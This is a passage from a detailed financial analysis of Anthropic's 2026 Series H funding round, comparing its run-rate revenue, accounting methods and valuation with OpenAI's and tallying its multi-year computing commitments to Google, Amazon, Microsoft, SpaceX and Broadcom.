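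The run rate may therefore have been several per cent higher than the revenue recorded in the accounts, perhaps because of refunds or unpaid bills. The gap would be smaller if Anthropic reached the $47 billion run rate later in May or grew unusually fast in July, and both are possible. An error of this size would hardly change anyone's view of the company.

Anthropic also seems to have given the Series H investors cautious forecasts. It had told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to press reports that Patience cites. Actual revenue was 6% higher and profit 74% higher.

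Rijo notes that the interim accounts for 2026 are unaudited, so no auditor has yet given a full opinion on the quarter in which the $47 billion figure falls. But anyone who bought shares in a company can sue it for publishing false figures in its prospectus, which makes these accounts much better evidence than a press release.

The accounts also can't show that the pace would last for a year, though revenue has exceeded it so far. A $47 billion pace implies $11.75 billion a quarter, and Anthropic had $17.0 billion in the third quarter. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, pointed out that the quarterly increase in revenue shrank for the first time, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) quotes the prospectus on future revenue: "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow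 at all."

### A single profitable quarter

The second quarter of 2026 was the only one of the last seven in which Anthropic made an operating profit. It did so because revenue grew much faster than the cost of computing. Based on the percentages Rijo quotes, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents.

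Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million, and gave two main causes. It had bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, at significantly higher prices than under its long-term contracts, and it had taken a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure that leaves out both the charitable charges and the shares it pays to staff. By that measure its profit rose slightly to about $2.5 billion, but its margin fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. The charitable charge is reasonable to exclude when judging the business. Pay in shares is harder to ignore, because staff would presumably want more cash if they didn't get it, and it came to $2.2 billion in the first half alone. The fall in the margin matters more than the headline loss,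 since it shows that Anthropic was paying more to serve each dollar of sales. (The net losses are far larger, but they come mostly from the revaluation of the convertible notes.)

### How secure the revenue is

Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment. A business that pays for usage can cut its spending within days or send the work to another company's model. Anthropic's contracts for computing capacity, however, can require it to pay for years, even for capacity it doesn't use.

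Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue and paid roughly $8.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Losing an average one of the five, with 5% of revenue, would have reduced third-quarter revenue by about $850 million, but revenue had been growing by several times that amount each quarter. Losing all five would have reduced third-quarter revenue to about $12.7 billion, still above the second quarter's total.

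Anthropic also depends on cloud marketplaces. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of first-half revenue, or about $7.8 billion. Customers who buy this way have their billing, and often their data, with a cloud company that also sells competing models. If one of the three promoted its own models more heavily or demanded a larger share of each sale, Anthropic would find it hard to move those customers elsewhere quickly.

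Nolan reported that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion. The $47 billion run rate can also include revenue from such customers. If their share was the same in May, they accounted for $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion of it.

The money was real, so this does not mean Anthropic overstated its past revenue. But the company should lose these sales if it enforces its policies, and the estimate covers only detected violations. The revenue also gives Anthropic a financial reason to look less carefully for violations. Even if these sales made up 7% of the May run rate, removing them all would have left it near $44 billion, far above April's figure.

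### A $100 sale through a cloud partner

When a business buys Claude through Amazon's marketplace, Amazon keeps part of the price. Anthropic can report such a sale in two ways. Suppose the customer pays $100 and Amazon's share is $20, an invented figure:

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Amazon's share, shown as a cost | $20 | – |
| Left for computing, staff and profit | $80 | $80 |

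Anthropic keeps the same $80 either way. The gross method only increases its reported revenue and costs, which makes its profit margin look smaller.

Under US accounting rules, whether a company counts the full price or only its share as revenue depends on which company actually provides the service to the customer. A hotel counts the full price of a room as revenue even if a booking website keeps a commission, while the website counts only the commission. This is harder to determine for cloud sales, because a marketplace may handle the billing, the customer's account and some of the technology.

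According to Patience, Anthropic considers itself the provider and the cloud companies its distribution channels, so it counts the full amount of a $100 sale through them as revenue and records the partners' shares under sales and marketing. Cape Fear Advisors found that the prospectus uses the same method. OpenAI, by contrast, treats Microsoft as the provider for sales through Microsoft's cloud. Patience estimates that OpenAI receives about $20 of a $100 sale there and reports only that $20.

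So if one customer spent $100 on Anthropic's models through a cloud company and another spent $100 on OpenAI's, Anthropic would report five times as much revenue as OpenAI. Only part of that difference comes from accounting. Anthropic and OpenAI also have different agreements with the cloud companies, so Anthropic keeps $80 and OpenAI keeps $20. These shares also cover different costs. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own computers for these sales, so OpenAI should have few costs to pay from its $20.

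According to the Free Press Journal's account of the Reuters report, OpenAI complains that Anthropic's revenue looks too high because it includes the cloud partners' share of each sale. This is a good reason not to compare the two companies' headline figures directly, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic broke the rules. Patience calls both the gross method, which includes that share, and the net method, which excludes it, permissible and defensible. Anthropic also used the gross method in a prospectus that the Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed.

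The accounts allow an estimate of how much the method matters. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026. If the partners' shares are all in that category, they can't have been more than

$3.17 billion ÷ $16.3 billion ≈ 19.5%

of total revenue. The true figure must be lower, because the same category includes advertising and other selling costs. If the partners kept 20% of each marketplace sale, for example, their share would be 20% of 48%, or 9.6% of revenue.

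| | Gross | Net, if partners keep 20% of their sales | Lowest possible net figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 run rate | $47 billion | about $42 billion | about $38 billion |
| September 2026 run rate | $71 billion | about $64 billion | about $57 billion |
| October 2026 run rate | $81 billion | about $73 billion | about $65 billion |

These estimates assume that the first half's proportions held in each of the three months. They suggest that the disputed amount is about a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, and at most a fifth. The gap between the run rate and the official revenue was small because both figures were gross. Patience had expected that gap to be perhaps the most discussed line in the prospectus.

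### Had Anthropic overtaken OpenAI?

In December 2025, when Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion, Dario Amodei told Fortune that the company's revenue might pass OpenAI's within a year. He called this "maybe even the most likely world", a remark Fortune (2026) reprinted in June.

By 20 October OpenAI was telling investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to one of Reuters' unnamed sources. It also said that growth had picked up after it released GPT-6 Astra. Its annualised revenue in May was therefore almost certainly below $50 billion, and probably well below.

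On the least favourable assumption about partners' shares, Anthropic's run rate was about $38 billion in May. OpenAI would have been level with it only if OpenAI's revenue grew by less than a third over the next five months. That is possible, but it fits poorly with OpenAI's forecast that it would then grow from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of December. If OpenAI had grown at even half that monthly pace since May, its revenue in May would have been about $33 billion or less. Anthropic had therefore probably overtaken OpenAI by the time of the Series H, though proving it would require OpenAI's second-quarter accounts.

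The evidence that Anthropic's run rate exceeded OpenAI's is stronger for the autumn. Anthropic's September run rate was at least $57 billion after subtracting the largest share that could have gone to partners, and OpenAI's was $50 billion three weeks later. By the end of October, Anthropic's minimum had risen to about $65 billion.

Counting both companies' revenue gross could give a different answer. If OpenAI receives $20 of every $100 spent on its models through Microsoft, each $1 billion it reports from those sales represents $5 billion of customers' spending. To match Anthropic's $71 billion, OpenAI would need about $5.3 billion of its $50 billion to come from such sales, which would mean customers were spending more than $26 billion a year on its models through Microsoft. That is a lot but can't be ruled out. A gross comparison shows which company's models attract more spending, but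 the net comparison is better for judging the companies themselves, because OpenAI can't spend the money that Microsoft keeps.

Anthropic's figure is also better documented than OpenAI's. Anthropic's October run rate appears in its prospectus, along with the formula and quarterly accounts that roughly agree with it. OpenAI's $50 billion comes from a person describing what the company said while trying to raise money. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that companies define annualised revenue differently, and that some base it on recent bookings, which customers may not have paid for yet. If OpenAI uses a more generous definition than Anthropic, Anthropic's real lead is larger than the reported one.

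The Ramp AI Index tracks the share of Ramp's business customers that pay for each AI company's products. Ramp is an American company that provides corporate cards and pays bills, so the index uses records of actual payments, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can influence how they are counted. But the index counts businesses rather than dollars, so a firm with one subscription weighs as much as a firm that spends $10 million. It covers only Ramp's customers, who are American and may use more technology than other firms. It also misses consumers, who are a large part of OpenAI's business, and a company that buys Claude through Amazon may show up only as a customer of Amazon. A lead in the index is good evidence of popularity among businesses like Ramp's customers, but poor evidence of higher total revenue.

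The latest figures for the two companies are:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | about $81 billion on 31 October | $50 billion by 20 October |
| Sales through cloud partners | counted gross | counted net |
| After removing partners' shares | at least about $65 billion | $50 billion |
| Company's own expectation | growth will slow, possibly sharply | $70 billion by the end of the year |
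| Source | prospectus | unnamed source, through Reuters |

OpenAI has cut prices on its cheaper models, says the cuts have increased usage, and has indicated that it may make more. Lower prices would put pressure on Anthropic too, since most of its customers pay by usage and can switch. Even if OpenAI reaches $70 billion by the end of December, it could pass Anthropic's net revenue only if the cloud partners' share is close to its upper limit and Anthropic has grown by less than about 7% since October.

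## The $965 billion valuation against OpenAI's $852 billion

OpenAI closed its own record round on 31 March 2026, eight weeks before the Series H. It raised $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, so Anthropic's valuation was 13% higher. Most adjustments that make the two figures more comparable widen that gap. The main reason to doubt Anthropic's lead is that OpenAI's price was set earlier than the closing date suggests.

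### Are the two prices comparable?

Most of the money in OpenAI's round came in a first part of $110 billion, which OpenAI announced on 27 February, according to investingLive (2026). If the later investors paid the same price, as is usual within a round, that price was three months old when Anthropic announced the Series H. Anthropic had also raised money in February, at a valuation of $380 billion, which was less than half of OpenAI's at the time.

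The sizes of the rounds also distort the comparison. A post-money valuation includes the new investment, and OpenAI's round was nearly twice as large as Anthropic's. Before the new money, investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion and Anthropic at $900 billion, a gap of 23%. Press reports often mixed the two measures. In late April, for example, *Anthropic Reportedly In Talks To Raise Funds At $900 Billion Valuation* (Chowdhry, 2026) compared Anthropic's $900 billion with OpenAI's $852 billion, although Bloomberg later clarified that the $900 billion excluded the new money.

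OpenAI had also not received all of its $122 billion, which its announcement called "committed capital" (OpenAI, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon had promised $50 billion of the total, but that $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The $852 billion valuation includes that $35 billion as if OpenAI already had it. Amazon and Google had also promised Anthropic tens of billions of dollars beyond what they put into the Series H, but the $965 billion valuation excludes that money.

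| Basis | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-money, as announced | $965 billion | $852 billion | 13% |
| Post-money, without conditional money | $965 billion | $817 billion | 18% |
| Pre-money | $900 billion | $730 billion | 23% |

The share count could matter more than any of this. At Forge's price of $589.01, the $965 billion valuation covers 1.64 billion shares, or 16.4 billion after the likely ten-for-one split. The fully diluted count at the November listing was about 18 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that 1.127 billion shares were sold to the public. Together with 313 million new shares for suppliers, these added up to 1.4 billion new shares to the count, which would have been at least 16.6 billion without them. The May valuation therefore covered nearly every possible share, including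 those that Amazon's notes could become. Counting only existing shares would have given a valuation of roughly $700 billion.

OpenAI gave no share count with its valuation. Companies normally use the fully diluted count, and OpenAI had good reason to do the same because it gives a higher valuation. OpenAI would be worth more than Anthropic on a full count only if it had left out shares equal to at least 13% of those it counted. That seems unlikely, but only a prospectus from OpenAI could rule it out.

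The rights attached to the shares probably make less difference. Series H investors got only basic protections, and OpenAI didn't describe its investors' terms. But Amazon's conditions are a valuable protection, because an investor that pays most of its money only if things go well can accept a higher price than one that pays it all upfront.

Suppliers also provided a larger share of OpenAI's round than of Anthropic's. Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell computing to OpenAI, promised $80 billion of its $122 billion, or about two thirds. Hyperscalers and memory makers supplied at most about 30% of Anthropic's round. A supplier can profit from its customer's orders even if it overpays for the shares, so its investment is weaker evidence of what the shares are worth.

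Many financial investors backed both companies. Twelve of the 28 firms that Anthropic named in May also appear in OpenAI's announcement, including Altimeter, Dragoneer and Sequoia. Altimeter's tie to OpenAI was therefore closer than the Financial Times account suggested. The overlap means that the difference in valuation can't be explained just by the two companies having different investors.

### Who was the most valuable AI startup?

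Quartz called Anthropic the most valuable AI startup on the day of the announcement. That was correct by each company's most recent valuation, as long as SpaceX doesn't count as an AI startup.

In May 2026, SpaceX was the most valuable private company with an AI laboratory. It had acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February, in a deal that valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion, almost 30% more than Anthropic was worth in May. But xAI made up only about $250 billion of that, and most of the rest came from rockets and the Starlink satellite network. Anthropic was therefore the most valuable private company whose main business was AI. SpaceX went public in June.

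SpaceX also earns money from Anthropic's success. Augment noted that SpaceX disclosed in a filing a contract under which Anthropic reportedly pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing.

Few other startups came close. Databricks, a data and AI software company that had already raised three rounds beyond a Series H, reached $134 billion in February (Fortune, 2026), about a seventh of Anthropic's valuation.

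It is harder to tell whether Anthropic was worth more than OpenAI on 28 May, because nobody set a new price for OpenAI that day. The answer depends on OpenAI's revenue and how much investors were willing to pay for each dollar of it.

### What investors paid for each dollar of revenue

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its annual revenue. For the Series H it was

$965 billion ÷ $47 billion ≈ 20.5

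OpenAI said in March that it was taking in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, which gives

$852 billion ÷ $24 billion = 35.5

OpenAI's investors paid far more for each dollar of revenue than Anthropic's did, and accounting explains only part of the difference. The lowest estimate of Anthropic's run rate after subtracting cloud partners' shares is $38 billion, which would raise its multiple to 25.4 times revenue.

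Investors pay many times a company's revenue when they expect its future profits to be much larger. A simplified example shows how growth, margins and spending affect the multiple. Suppose investors want a return of 15% a year and expect to sell in three years, when the company will be worth 25 times its annual profit. If revenue grows fivefold by then and a quarter of it is profit, the multiple they can pay today is

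(5 × 0.25 × 25) ÷ 1.15³ ≈ 20.5

That happens to equal the multiple in the Series H. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Multiple investors can pay today |
|---|---|
| Revenue grows fivefold, 25% profit margin | 20.5 |
| Revenue only triples | 12.3 |
| Profit margin is 20% | 16.4 |
| The company sells new shares that reduce investors' stake by 10% | 18.5 |

The last row covers expected spending. A company that needs more cash than it earns has to borrow or sell more shares, which leaves existing investors with a smaller part of the eventual profit.

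By these standards Anthropic should have had the higher multiple. OpenAI's revenue had grown sixfold in 15 months, from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024. Anthropic's run rate grew about nineteenfold over nearly the same period, from $1 billion in December 2024 to $19 billion in March 2026. Anthropic was also about to report its first operating profit, while OpenAI was still losing money, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Closes $122 Billion Round at $852 Billion Valuation*. OpenAI also had more than $665 billion in chip and data-centre commitments, according to a July report by The Information cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

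OpenAI's revenue understated the value of its user base. In March, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but only a little over 50 million subscribers. Investors could hope that OpenAI would earn money from the rest, for instance through advertising. A trial of ads had reached $100 million in annualised revenue in less than six weeks. The large share of funding that came from suppliers probably also helped keep the price up.

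The multiples give a rough estimate of OpenAI's value at the end of May. If investors had still paid 35.5 times revenue, OpenAI would have matched Anthropic's $965 billion with revenue of $27 billion a year, only 13% more than in March, which is entirely possible. But Anthropic's own multiple fell by about a quarter between February and May. If OpenAI's had fallen as much, OpenAI would have needed about $36 billion in annual revenue, probably more than it had. Deutscher also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later admitted to a slowdown in the first half of the year, which would not have encouraged investors to keep paying such a high multiple. Anthropic was probably the more valuable company in May, but this is less certain than the headlines implied.

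### Why the valuation rose two and a half times in three months

A valuation can rise because revenue grows or because investors pay more for each dollar of it. Anthropic's run rate was $14 billion at the Series G in February, and the multiple was 27.1. The change from then to May splits into two parts:

- revenue: $47 billion ÷ $14 billion ≈ 3.36
- multiple: 20.5 ÷ 27.1 ≈ 0.76

Multiplied together, they give the rise from $380 billion to $965 billion:

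3.36 × 0.76 ≈ 2.54

Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its valuation between February and May. At February's multiple of run-rate revenue, the company would have been worth about $1.28 trillion in May, rather than $965 billion. The multiple had also fallen before February, from up to 37 times run-rate revenue at the Series F in September 2025.

Much of the fall in the multiple came from revenue growing after investors had more or less settled on a price. By mid-April investors were offering about $800 billion, when the run rate was a little above $30 billion, as Patience recorded. That is almost 27 times revenue, practically the same as in February, so they seem to have applied the old multiple to the new sales figure. By the end of April the offers had passed $900 billion, and the pre-money price then stayed near that level while the run rate rose by about half.

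Investors may also have expected growth to slow, which it did over the summer. A company with $47 billion in revenue can't keep tripling its sales every three months for long, and an investor who expects slower growth should pay a lower multiple.

These calculations all depend on run-rate revenue. The Series H valued Anthropic at 108 times the roughly $8.9 billion it took in over the twelve months to March, but only about 14 times its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. For a company growing this fast, the choice of period affects the multiple more than any difference between Anthropic and OpenAI does.

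### Resale prices in the spring

Investors who could not get into the round had to buy from existing shareholders. Quartz reported that at least one institution was prepared to invest up to $5 billion but could not get a meeting with Anthropic's chief financial officer. Such demand can push resale prices well above the round's price.

Resale prices are much weaker evidence of a company's value, though, because so few shares change hands. A $50 million trade that values Anthropic at $1.1 trillion involves less than 0.005% of the company, and the buyer may be the most eager of the many investors who missed out. Companies can also restrict who may buy their shares, so a seller who finds a buyer at a high price cannot always complete the sale. Forge publishes a daily price for about 200 private companies, but describes it as indicative, meaning an estimate rather than an offer to trade.

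Fees make the prices even harder to interpret. A buyer who paid the Series H price plus the one-time 20% fee that Garfinkle's insider described spent about $707 a share, which implies a valuation of nearly $1.16 trillion. The seller, however, received only the Series H price.

Prices could also differ widely within a month. In April, the tender offer for employees' shares still used the $350 billion valuation from February, while investors were offering Anthropic new money at about $800 billion. Neither a tender price nor a broker's quote is a good substitute for the Series H price, because professional investors put in tens of billions of dollars at that price.

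### OpenAI's attempt to regain the lead

OpenAI had a chance to respond to Anthropic's valuation in the autumn, after its own growth had recovered. Altman told Fortune on 12 September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". A few days later, the Financial Times reported that investors had approached OpenAI about a private round at about $1.2 trillion. OpenAI thought it deserved at least $1.5 trillion, according to a New York Times report summarised by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. Dina wrote that this would roughly double OpenAI's last valuation, using the $730 billion pre-money figure. Measured against $852 billion, the increase would be 76%.

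By the end of September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, not counting the new money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) reported that people familiar with the plan had described it to Bloomberg as a bridge round, which gives a company cash to last until its listing. That valuation would have put OpenAI well above Anthropic's $965 billion.

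OpenAI wanted to finish before Anthropic listed. Reuters' sources said the two companies were courting many of the same investors, according to a 20 October summary in Free Press Journal. OpenAI had met sovereign wealth funds and other long-term investors the week of Anthropic's investor day. One source said OpenAI also wanted to avoid a side-by-side comparison with Anthropic's accounts. SoftBank and MGX, both existing shareholders, were in talks to take part.

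The sales figures hurt OpenAI's case. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in September that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. The lower figure raised a $1.4 trillion valuation from about 20 times revenue, much like Anthropic's multiple in May, to 28 times.

Some investors then reduced their commitments during a wider fall in AI stocks, and OpenAI lowered its target to about $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report covered in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). On 6 November investors wired $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI hoped for up to $9 billion more. OpenAI had cut its valuation by about 11%, but the revenue figure had fallen by more than a quarter, so investors were still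 paying 25 times revenue.

| Date (2026) | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | not settled | $1.2 trillion offered, at least $1.5 trillion wanted |
| 30 September | at least $30 billion sought | about $1.4 trillion, pre-money |
| 31 October | about $20 billion sought | – |
| 6 November | $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion |

OpenAI struggled to raise the rest. CNBC reported a total of $15 billion on 12 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), but in early December the Financial Times still put the secured amount at about $11 billion. CNBC may have counted promises as well as cash. By early December, OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a financial adviser who said that none of their wealthy clients was interested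 and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". The listing, at about $1.5 trillion, probably made OpenAI's shares harder to sell. Fund managers could now buy shares in a faster-growing competitor at a lower multiple, read its published accounts, and sell on any trading day. But OpenAI had lowered its target almost three weeks before Anthropic listed, so the listing can't be the only cause. Landymore also cites investors' worries about OpenAI's spending and its opaque finances. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $13.5 billion, more than the $11 billion it had raised.

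OpenAI's new valuation rests on much less evidence than Anthropic's did in May. The $11 billion bought less than 1% of OpenAI, and at least some of it probably came from shareholders who would have suffered if the price had fallen further.

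## What the money was for

In its May announcement, Anthropic named three uses for the $65 billion: safety and interpretability research, more computing capacity to meet demand for Claude, and the products and partnerships its customers rely on. Computing is by far the most expensive of these, and by November the company had promised to pay its suppliers almost fourteen times what it raised.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. A model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, rather than from rules written by hand, so people can't simply read how it works. Researchers look for patterns of activity that match an idea, such as a particular city or an intention to deceive, and then strengthen or block a pattern to see whether the answers change. If this worked reliably, a developer could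 check whether a model that behaves well in tests does so for the right reasons.

The announcement did not say how much would go to each use. A breakdown would not necessarily have shown what spending the round made possible, because Anthropic could move its other money between uses. Suppose it had already planned to spend $1 billion of revenue on safety research. It could pay for that research from the Series H instead and spend the revenue on computing. It could then truthfully say that investors had funded safety research, although it would be doing no more of it than before.

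### Cash at the end of June

Anthropic did not initially need new money from investors to pay its bills. In the first half of 2026, its operations generated $3.93 billion in cash, and it spent only $482 million of that on buildings and equipment, as Tully found in the prospectus. That left about $3.45 billion.

Anthropic also had little time to spend the money, since the half-year ended 33 days after the announcement. Its operating costs in the second quarter were about $10.6 billion, or $3.5 billion a month. Even if the Series H had covered all of June's costs, more than $60 billion would have been left.

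According to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with larger cash reserves than Anthropic at the end of June. Tully puts those reserves at $122 billion and Mowshowitz at $131 billion. Both used the October prospectus, whose accounts ended on 30 June, so they probably counted different things. Tully's figure covers cash and short-term investments. It would leave out investments with more than a year to run and money set aside for a particular purpose, such as the deposit Anthropic made for Broadcom's benefit in April. Those items could plausibly make up the other $9 billion.

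Capital spending was $482 million, about 3% of revenue, which is very little for a company expanding its computing so fast. Anthropic could keep it low because its suppliers own the data centres and chips and charge for their use. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data centre. Anthropic will therefore mostly use the Series H money to pay future bills rather than build anything, and one would expect a large unspent balance a month after the round.

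Even unspent, the cash helps Anthropic reassure suppliers. A supplier that builds a data centre for one customer, often with borrowed money, has to believe that the customer can pay for years. In December 2025 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce. He said it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Cash reserves make that plan easier to follow.

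### What a gigawatt buys

According to the May announcement, Amazon would supply up to five gigawatts of new computing capacity, and Google and Broadcom another five. SpaceX would give Anthropic access to chips at two of its data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The announcement gave no price for any of the three deals.

A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Over a year, one gigawatt could supply roughly 800,000 American homes. Data-centre companies use the unit because power is hard to get quickly and limits how many chips a site can run. The amount of computing each gigawatt supports depends on how efficient the chips are.

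SpaceX's contract gives the best idea of the scale. Citing SpaceX's stock-market filing, Augment reported that Colossus 1, in Memphis, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity, or 0.3 gigawatts. At that rate one gigawatt runs

220,000 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 733,000 chips

The ten gigawatts from Amazon, Google and Broadcom would equal the power of about 33 sites like Colossus 1. That capacity will mostly use Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), so the number of chips will differ from the number at 33 such sites.

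Turning gigawatts into dollars is much harder. SpaceX's reported $1.25 billion a month, payable until May 2029, comes to $15 billion a year for 0.3 gigawatts:

$15 billion ÷ 0.3 = $50 billion a year per gigawatt

Amazon's contract looks absurdly cheap by comparison. The $110 billion that Anthropic promised to spend there averages $11 billion a year, for up to five gigawatts:

$11 billion ÷ 5 = $2.2 billion a year per gigawatt

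Differences between the chips can't alone explain a gap of more than twentyfold. The $110 billion is a minimum, and Amazon will deliver at most five gigawatts over several years, so the real price per gigawatt must be far higher than $2.2 billion. SpaceX's price is probably high because its chips were already running when Anthropic badly needed them. Augment ties the whole monthly payment to Colossus 1, but if the payment also covers part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's price per gigawatt is lower than $50 billion. Multiplying the announcement's gigawatts by any single price would therefore give a meaningless total.

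By October Anthropic had expanded its SpaceX deal to as much as $120.5 billion in spending, and the monthly bill was due to reach about $3.1 billion in December, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic is not committed to the full amount, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the agreements' fixed periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December until the contracts ended in June. But SpaceX, whose own AI laboratory, xAI, competes with Anthropic, could also cancel and take the chips back at a time when Anthropic had no replacement.

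### The contracts behind the totals

Series H investors knew about only a small part of what Anthropic would soon owe. In early June, Augment found three large obligations on the public record, totaling about $181 billion: more than $100 billion to Amazon, about $45 billion to SpaceX, and a chip lease of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were helping to finance. Before the prospectus appeared, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* put the total at almost three times as much.

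The 26 October prospectus gave terms for the main contracts. The figures below come from Zinner, except the Broadcom total, which comes from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
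| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | a serious breach, or capacity that never arrives |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | five years for the largest lease | not given |

With some exceptions, Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". For example, if the minimum for Google were $10 billion in a given period and Anthropic spent only $8 billion, it would still owe the other $2 billion (these figures are invented).

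Journalists who added up these contracts reached very different totals. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives two, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), published the same day, gives another.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | purchases of cloud computing | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimate for capacity that starts in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
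| $630 billion | seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases | Tully |
| up to $750 billion | cloud purchases and chip leases | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | all purchase commitments and leases in the filing of 2 November | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | the same, in the filing of 10 November | EconoTimes |

Most of the October totals are consistent once chip leases and future capacity are counted separately. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX account for $389.9 billion. Smaller cloud companies, including Nscale and Lambda, bring the sum to Kahn's $475 billion. Adding $161.2 billion for Broadcom's leases gives about $636 billion, close to Tully's total.

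Kahn's higher figure probably includes Anthropic's estimate for extra TPU capacity that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic put this at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on how much capacity arrives and at what price, and left it out of its own table of commitments. The sum would then be

$475 billion + $125.2 billion + $150 billion ≈ $750 billion

The $125.2 billion in this sum is the rent on one five-year lease of Broadcom equipment. It is $36 billion less than Rijo's figure for all Broadcom leases, and $36 billion is also the size of the chip lease that Augment described in June. The smaller number therefore probably leaves out that earlier lease. (Forlini says Anthropic signed its $417 billion of contracts on 31 December 2025. That looks like a misreading of an accounting date, because the Amazon and SpaceX agreements date from April 2026 or later.)

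The October filing left the official total blank. A week later Anthropic put it at $895.4 billion, which covers everything it had signed by 30 September and some contracts from the following weeks. Its minimum with Google had risen to $121.3 billion, but that accounts for only a small part of the increase. The rest probably comes from new contracts and conditional ones, which earlier counts would have left out.

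### How much Anthropic can cancel

Tully calculated that Anthropic could not cancel $441 billion (70%) of the $630 billion. The Broadcom leases and the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $430.6 billion, so they probably account for nearly all of that amount.

Of the November total of $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is in contracts that Anthropic or the supplier can already end, or that take effect only if certain conditions are met, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). For instance, a supplier may still have to borrow money, find a site or get a permit. The remaining 76% of the total is firm.

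But that 76% almost certainly includes the SpaceX contracts, which Anthropic can leave next year. Radar Digital reports that only $4.3 billion of the bills due in the twelve months after September come from the conditional or cancellable group. SpaceX alone would charge about $31 billion from December to the end of that period, so it can't be in the group. The likely reason is that nobody could yet use the right to cancel. Taking out SpaceX's $120.5 billion as well gives

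$895.4 billion − $213.8 billion − $120.5 billion = $561.1 billion

or 63% of the total. Anthropic is therefore bound to pay somewhere between 63% and 76%, provided its suppliers deliver. Some payments could also come on top. In November the company estimated that contracts without a fixed value would cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, which would take the whole bill above $1 trillion.

These commitments differ from ordinary debt because Anthropic has not yet received most of what it will pay for. If a supplier fails to build a data centre, Anthropic loses the capacity but doesn't owe the money. About half of the $895.4 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

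### How long $65 billion would last

The Series H equals 7.3% of the $895.4 billion in bills, but Anthropic already has the $65 billion, while the bills are spread over nineteen years. The table shows how long $65 billion would cover each bill if Anthropic had no other income.

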